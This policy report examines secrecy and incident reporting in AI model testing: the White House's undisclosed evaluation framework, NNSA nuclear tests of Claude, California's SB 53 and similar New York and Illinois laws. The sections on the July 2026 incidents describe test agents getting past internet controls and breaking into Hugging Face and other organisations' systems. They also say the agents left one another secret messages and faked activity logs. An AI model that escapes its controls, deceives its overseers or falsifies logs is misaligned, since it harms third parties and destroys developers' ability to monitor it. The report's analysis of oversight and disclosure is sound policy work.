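On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed the framework in Washington the next day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

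The framework apparently covers only closed models so far. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending it to open ones. For an open model, 30 days of early access would be useful only if the developer held back the weights for that long.

Neither the agencies nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but he did not say what the testers found. If a company says nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether the company submitted it for review or, if so, how the model did.

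US government testing is more secretive than METR's and SecureBio's private contracts, which at least let the evaluators name the model and describe their access. Companies have an incentive to mention a government test because it sounds reassuring. Without a published standard, mentioning one mainly shows that the company handed over the model.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 1 September it sued four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government is running a regulatory system whose rules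 only a few companies have seen. The group wanted the records by 30 September because new models were going through the process every few weeks and Congress was about to decide on the liability protections that GOLD EAGLE uses.

The complaint seeks the framework's text, the terms and names of participants, the rules for choosing trusted partners, and the legal authority for the programme. It expressly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold, so even a complete victory would not reveal how any model performed.

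The science office responded quickly with 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, published the first of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Grey boxes covered nearly everything, but the pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

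On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 such records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September. The plaintiff's lawyer had described the coming agreement as a production schedule, so the government may have kept to the schedule without releasing any records.

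The letter came with an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, and that another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to its first approved organisations, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they had finished the framework.

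| Material | Is it classified? | Government's reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark and threshold | Yes, under the June order | Not part of the lawsuit |
| Text of the framework | An official said no in August; the October letter claims national security secrecy | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, and privilege |
| Names of trusted partners | The letter claims national security secrecy | The same law, national security, and commercial confidentiality |
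| Legal authority | No such claim | Privilege: the record is a draft order discussed with government lawyers |
| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | Unknown | The index lists no such record |
| Results of individual reviews | Unknown | Not part of the lawsuit; nobody has to publish them |

The claim about the framework's text is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to records properly classified under an executive order. Perhaps the official was wrong, or referred to a different version. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, only people with security clearances should have seen it at the meeting with companies. Officials can also classify a record after somebody requests it, but the standing classification rules require a senior official to take part and to consider each document separately.

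The other reasons vary in strength. Commercial confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding the trusted partners' names, since the government says they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and it is not obvious how a description of a testing programme qualifies. Privilege protects officials' discussions before a decision, so it fits the draft order of 24 May better than a finished framework that officials have shown to industry. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request and has argued that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege.

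Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. A judge could order the government to release the parts of the framework that are not secret, but courts usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, argued in The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Publishing the benchmark would show foreign governments which attacks American agencies can recognise, and developers could train their models on the questions. These concerns hardly apply to how long a review lasts, how a result can be disputed or who is told when a model crosses the threshold.

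Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because they can't see the classified criteria. A developer's engineers might also learn that the model had crossed the threshold but lack the clearance to hear which tasks it completed, which would make it harder to design a safeguard against those tasks.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

Nuclear weapons evaluations are an earlier and better documented example of testing in which the tester cannot tell the developer everything. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, has formally partnered with Anthropic since February 2024. NNSA staff know which facts about weapon design are secret, but most Anthropic staff do not and so cannot judge whether an alarming answer from Claude is correct, harmless or already public.

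The NNSA tested a version of Claude that Anthropic supplied for a top-secret government system. Government specialists could ask it questions that would themselves reveal secrets if typed into the public service. Anthropic could not see the questions or the answers. The Energy Department already had servers in Amazon's top-secret cloud, according to Matthew Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* (Wired, 2025).

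According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic therefore knew roughly how its model had done, but probably not which answers had worried the testers. Anthropic does not publish the results, so the public did not learn even roughly how the model had done.

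After about a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters may be dangerous. The list was controlled but unclassified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it without security clearances, and other companies could use it too. Anthropic built a classifier from the list to separate worrying nuclear conversations, such as requests for help with a weapon, from harmless ones, such as a student's question about how fission works.

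Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. It tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts rather than on customers' conversations or classified material. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms.

The second figure doesn't rule out false alarms in real use. If a test contained 300 harmless prompts and the classifier flagged none, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1%. In a service with millions of conversations a day, even a small fraction of 1% would affect many people. Anthropic found false alarms once it used the classifier on real traffic, particularly when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. A further check, which looked at groups of flagged conversations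 together, identified these as harmless.

The classifier also missed roughly one dangerous prompt in twenty, in a test that did not use prompts from real attackers. These figures measure the classifier's performance, not whether Claude could give useful help with a weapon, which is what the NNSA had set out to learn.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told Wired that a model might do poorly in such tests simply because it had never been trained on sensitive nuclear data. A reassuring result would then be weak evidence that the testers' questions, or a classifier based on them, were thorough. The NNSA may have a good answer, but it could hardly give one in public without discussing what it asked and what Claude replied.

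Still, the arrangement produced a usable safeguard from a secret test. The NNSA did not have to reveal the finding, because Anthropic needed only a description of what to look for. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers. Under the June order, the NSA could do something comparable for cyber capabilities by giving every developer an unclassified list of the behaviours it is worried about. The government has not disclosed whether the framework provides for this.

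### Can a model's answer be secret from the moment it appears?

Ordinary classification requires an authorised official to judge that disclosing the information would harm national security, and the information generally has to belong to the government or be under its control. A chatbot's answer on a private researcher's laptop meets neither condition.

Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material that can fuel them, or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not mention where the data came from, who produced them or what computer they are on. Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the phrase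 is not in the Act.

Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data covers AI output. If a model works out an accurate and still secret detail of a weapon from public physics papers, the answer is Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it, even if the training data contained no secret documents and nobody in government knows the answer exists. Most answers about nuclear weapons would not qualify, because the government has declassified a great deal, including the basic physics of fission. A tester without a clearance has no reliable way to tell whether a given answer is Restricted Data.

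The Energy Department's regulations are a little less absolute. Under these rules, the department may classify nuclear information that private parties generate without a government contract, and it must publish a notice when it does. This suggests that such information is classified only if the department decides to classify it. The department used this power in 2001 for parts of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company had developed. A company with a known technology can negotiate with the department, but it is unclear how the rule applies to text that a chatbot has just generated.

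The courts have never settled whether the government can apply the Act to private speech. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned publication. The government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

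Both sides can find support in that history. The judge accepted that information assembled from public sources could be restricted, and a model assembles its answers in much the same way. But the ban failed in practice once somebody else reached similar conclusions, and the First Amendment protects publishers from nearly all such bans. In *The Progressive Case and the Atomic Energy Act* (1980), the law professor Mary Cheh warned of the dangers of giving the government this kind of control over information. With AI, the government might have a stronger argument that secrecy is necessary, since detailed instructions could do more harm than a magazine's general explanation. But it would have more trouble showing that secrecy could work, at least if anyone can download the model and ask it the same questions.

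### What this means for a private tester

Suppose a researcher at a small nonprofit jailbreaks a chatbot and gets what looks like a detailed nuclear weapon design. O'Brien and colleagues warned that merely receiving it might be a crime. That risk seems fairly small for someone acting in good faith, because the Atomic Energy Act's offence of acquiring Restricted Data requires an intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

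Passing the answer on is riskier. A person who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used against the United States, or to a foreign nation's advantage, can face up to ten years in prison. A researcher who posted the full answer online would have trouble denying that foreign governments could read it. The government could also ask a court to forbid publication, as it did in 1979.

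Under a separate provision, current and former government employees and contractors, and the contractors' staff, commit an offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to someone not authorised to have it, whatever their motives. The provision covers contractors of any federal agency, so it could apply to evaluators with a government contract and to employees of the large AI companies, many of which work for the government. An evaluator who emailed the transcript to a developer's safety team would be sending it to people who probably have no clearance, although the developer's logs might already contain the same answer.

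The researcher can't easily check whether the answer is right, either. People with clearances are generally not allowed to comment on the accuracy of supposed nuclear secrets that appear in public, since even a denial would help to narrow down the truth. Specialists without clearances can spot obvious mistakes but can't confirm the most important details. The researcher may therefore find nobody outside the government who can tell whether the finding is trivial or extremely dangerous.

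In coordinated disclosure, a tester normally starts by sending the developer full steps to reproduce the problem. For a suspected nuclear secret, it would be safer to stop the test, tell the developer which model and safeguard failed without including the model's answer, and ask the Energy Department how to hand over the rest. The developer could use that description to start repairing the safeguard. But the Act gives a tester who does this no immunity, and officials might take the tester's laptop as well as the transcript.

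Better still, private testers can avoid producing the information. They can measure whether a model refuses nuclear requests without trying to get a correct weapon design from it, or use harmless substitutes, as the protein researchers did with toxins. Such tests can reveal that a safeguard is weak, but not how much a determined person would gain from getting past it. For nuclear weapons, only governments can lawfully find that out in any detail.

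## California's SB 53 and the July 2026 test escapes

Secrecy law can stop a tester from telling a developer what the developer's model produced. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), by contrast, requires AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. SB 53 probably did not require either company to report these break-ins.

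### Who must report, and what counts

The duty falls on "frontier developers", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state attorney general can pursue. The act sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report.

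In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) knew of only two companies that qualified as frontier developers under SB 53, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as a large one (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Anthropic's newer models have probably made it a frontier developer since then, but this is hard to confirm because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

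A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" that involves one of its frontier models. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury;
- the model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

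SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. LawAI points out that the definition excludes any cyberattack directed by a person, however large.

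The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was connected with the developer's internal use of the model.

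### Where the reports go

Both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where the public can report confidentially. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. The act doesn't require a developer that discovers an incident to tell the public, other developers or the victim.

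SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Depending on their wording, the confidentiality terms of a classified test could therefore exempt the developer from its duty to report an incident to California.

SB 53 mentions outside evaluators mainly in its rules on transparency reports. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can do this in a system card. The act does not require the developer to name the evaluators, publish their conclusions or disclose how long they had to test the model. OpenAI could presumably comply by writing that outside organisations had tested a model for biological risks, without mentioning that SecureBio had four days to do so. The developer may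 also redact material to protect trade secrets or security, though it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. METR's early access to GPT-5.6 Sol therefore didn't trigger a transparency report, and a model that a company never releases doesn't need one. Large developers must still send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are also confidential.

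An evaluator's private finding may matter more under the rule that bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company could break this rule by telling the public that outside tests had found nothing after it had received an alarming result, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Why a test result rarely counts

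Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives better advice on making a pathogen than any human expert, and the developer believes the result. The developer still has no incident to report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Claude Fable 5 would fall outside the definition of an incident for the same reasons. LawAI notes that companies need not tell Cal OES about even a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk unless it has caused harm or the model was deceiving its developer.

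Deception is the only category of reportable incident that a harmless test could plausibly trigger, and the exclusion for evaluations removes the most likely cases. If a tester sets out to see whether a model will disable its monitoring and it does, the developer does not have to report it. The developer may have to report the same behaviour if it occurs unprompted during an ordinary programming test and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

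A narrow duty has some merit, because developers run enormous numbers of tests and a small state office could not assess every worrying score. But LawAI researchers Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the required report is so brief that the law could cover many more events without adding much work. They also object that a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to tell whether it involved deception or a greater risk to the public, even though the report is meant to start that investigation.

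### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, running them on its own systems with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never intended to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the unreleased model was mainly responsible. Copies of the models, working as agents, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

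OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw models using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the people who led that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

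KQED reported that Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. Hugging Face was therefore also the first to tell the public. The models had used accounts on several other services too, and OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of those services.

### Anthropic, Irregular and three other organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the review. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations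 that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

| | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest activity | Unauthorised internet access in May; Hugging Face's servers from 11 July | April, for the three incidents disclosed in July |
| Who detected the break-in | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| When the developer recognised its own role | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| When the developer told those affected | By 21 July | From 27 July; it was still trying to reach one organisation on 30 July |
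| When the public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July from Anthropic |

Irregular, the security firm that later tested GLM-5.3, hosted the environment for the Anthropic tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the environment as one of the firm's own evaluation environments and says the simulated target had addresses inside Irregular's network. Anthropic supplied the models and had the transcripts. It also supplied the prompt, which wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. It is less clear where Claude itself was running, since Anthropic says only that the models reached the internet "from within or while interacting with" Irregular's environment.

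Irregular found that models from several of its customers had attacked the same real organisation, whose web address matched the name of a fictional company in the test. Irregular waited to publish until all the customers concerned had made their own statements, and it did not name them. It says it had already fixed the problem and made sure that those affected knew. An evaluator that works for several developers may be the only one able to see that they share a problem, but SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone, because it is not a developer.

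In August, Anthropic discovered another case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic traced all four incidents to evaluations built by the same partner. The delay shows a weakness in the 15-day limit, which starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A company that rarely reads its own test records could go months without having to report anything.

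UK AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. Unlike in Irregular's test, the evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). SB 53 did not require UK AISI, an outside evaluator, to report the incident.

### Did either company have to report?

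Three of the four categories are fairly easy to rule out for both companies.

| Type of critical safety incident | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with weights causing death or injury | No: no known injuries | No: no known injuries, and Claude did not copy itself elsewhere |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No: an unsupervised cyberattack, but with no deaths and nothing like $1 billion in known damage | No: the known losses were small |
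| Loss of control causing death or injury | No: arguably a loss of control, but no known injuries | No, for the same reason |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Probably not |

Arnold and Llerena doubted that the deception category applied to OpenAI's July case. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this, and arguably they had just used every available means to complete the task. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks, not deception or an attack on a real company.

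The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, published a report on the models' behaviour. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log the developer relies on looks much more like deception than finding an unexpected route to an answer.

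The requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident was too far removed from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. But the act lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's models had done both. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The act does not specify a baseline for the increase in risk, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

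California took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't answer the question about the faked logs.

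If the incident did qualify, the reporting deadline would also depend on when OpenAI discovered it, and the act does not define discovery. If discovery came on 20 July, when the company linked its tests to Hugging Face, the deadline was 4 August. If what its staff saw in late May was already enough, the deadline passed in June. METR and Redwood could not settle the date of discovery, because they had agreed with OpenAI to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how well the company had responded to what it knew.

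The argument for deception is weaker in Anthropic's case. The models used an open connection that nobody had told them about, and in their recorded reasoning they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One of Irregular's scenarios included an instruction to avoid detection by a simulated company, but SB 53 covers deception of the developer. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, which is worrying, though it did not hide this from Anthropic. Anthropic describes the episode as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description serves the company's interests, but the published facts mostly support it.

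The public would have learned nothing from a report to Cal OES, and OpenAI and Anthropic published far more than the act requires. But when disclosure is voluntary, a company chooses which incidents to describe. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a hijacked German website that the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

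### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is relying on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate security or monitoring and misled the public about it. Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents" and complained that OpenAI had not given details of dozens of the others, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works.

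Neither account mentions a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, which is consistent with Cal OES's view that the rule did not apply. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has been open about its investigation. The suit could still reveal facts that SB 53 did not, because the state can demand documents in court. Alabama had already sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

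### Attempts to widen the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

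The proposal would cover both July events, because it applies to models before release and does not require an injury. But the quoted wording requires monitoring and not reporting, so a company could detect a break-in and still have no duty to tell Cal OES unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. Hugging Face's chief executive had gone further on 3 August, calling for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. OpenAI's definition is limited to security breaches, so it would also leave out a model that showed a dangerous ability in biology.

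Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection would be strongest if California applied the new duties to small companies. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

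State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits of leading developers and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have given the state several ways to get involved. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in defending the bill, but Calvin also thinks that mandatory audits would have helped. In February, Wiener had said that audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In September, he and the lawmakers behind similar acts in New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on a common pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish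 safety pact*, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn about risk from an event. Events that might qualify include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Less urgent incidents could have longer deadlines, and a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. They also want officials to be able to demand more information after a report, because the four items SB 53 requires would answer few of the questions experts asked about Hugging Face. Their criteria would finally cover a dangerous capability found only in a test, though developers and officials might still disagree about which results were surprising enough to report.

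Newsom's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the act's annual review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. In that review, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Cal OES can accept equivalent federal rules in place of California's, but the act gives it no power to add new kinds of incident, so adding them would take another law.

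*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, is more favourable to the act. It describes SB 53 as a first step that lets companies manage their own risks while the state collects evidence and checks what they claim. But it concludes that California will have to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and will need a stronger field of evaluators. It also lists how incident reports are sorted among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. The report may have some influence, since one of its writers now works at Cal OES. Another writer has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

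No amendment to SB 53 is known to have passed since the July disclosures. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In September the company backed four other California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Those bills could make outside testing more common without changing what a developer has to report.

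### If a university lab made the discovery

Suppose a university lab in California downloads an open-weight model and tests it on the lab's own closed network. The model gets past the controls around it and breaks into another of the lab's machines, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the lab is affected.

The lab does not have to report this to anyone under SB 53. It is not a frontier developer, and fine-tuning the model would not make it one, because the definition depends on how much computing power the lab itself has used. If the lab tells the developer, the developer probably has no duty to report either, since the test caused no injury and only showed what the model can do. For a model below the 10^26 threshold, the act only encourages developers to report incidents.

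The answer would change if the lab lost control of a frontier model during the experiment and someone was injured as a result. The developer would then have to report the incident once it found out, because the reporting duty covers its models wherever they run. But the act would not require the lab to tell the developer.

The lab may voluntarily report its finding through the Cal OES portal, though the form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the lab may have no good answer. It can also tell the developer, CERT/CC or CAISI, or publish a description. The lab probably didn't have to accept a confidentiality agreement to download the model, so it is freer to disclose its finding than METR was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

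The act does little to protect the lab or its staff. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for an incident, so whistleblower protection is broader than the duty to report. No contract or company policy may prevent them from making such a disclosure.

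LawAI stresses that organisations that evaluate models get no such protection from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. Contractors are also left out, although AI companies often use them for safety tests. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described an earlier draft as protecting "employees and contractors" of large developers, but by September the committee described protections for employees only.

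California's general whistleblower law may protect the lab's employees from retaliation by their university if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, but a dangerous capability is not in itself illegal. That law also does not stop an AI company from refusing the lab access to its next model, closing the lab's account or suing the lab for breach of contract.

Someone at the developer who receives the lab's email may be better protected than the lab. A covered employee who reasonably believes that the finding reveals a catastrophic danger from the company's activities is protected when reporting it to the attorney general. This protection does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. Two former OpenAI employees believe the company dismissed them over contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

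Putting contractors back into the law would help paid testers such as Accenture's consultants. It might not help METR, which takes no money from AI companies, and it would do nothing for a university lab that has no agreement with the developer. To cover both, the law would have to protect anyone who reports a serious risk in good faith, and treat a ban or a lawsuit as retaliation.

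## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of California's SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and Illinois also makes the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year. Neither law requires an outside evaluator who finds a dangerous capability to warn anyone about it.

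### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new wording is in a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January.

SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue determine which developers the RAISE Act covers and which have extra duties. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

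A critical safety incident has the same definition as in California. It covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, as well as cases where a model dangerously deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception.

New York's original definition was wider. The bill as introduced in the State Senate included the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the version Hochul signed in December in similar terms. A universal jailbreak or OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could well have met that definition. The amendments therefore removed the wording most likely to bring an outsider's finding to the state's attention. In exchange, developers got nearly the same rules in both states, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says spared them much of the extra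 work that opponents of state laws had predicted.

Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from the public records law, but DIGIT may share them with other government bodies and must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

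Unlike California's Cal OES, DIGIT can also write regulations, and the act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It might use this power to ask for alarming test results, although a developer could object that the legislature deliberately left them out of the definition.

### When an outsider's report starts the clock

The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Hochul's memo of December 2025, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the first trigger. Under that wording, a company could have delayed its report by keeping its investigation open.

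The source of the facts doesn't matter, so an email from an outsider can start the 72-hour reporting period. Suppose a customer sends a developer logs showing that the developer's model falsified the developer's own monitoring records during ordinary work, in a way that points to a much greater risk of catastrophe. The developer would probably have to report this within 72 hours even if its engineers were still checking, and it could file a corrected report later. An accusation without evidence would probably not be enough. The act doesn't define "reasonable belief", but the phrase clearly means less than certainty.

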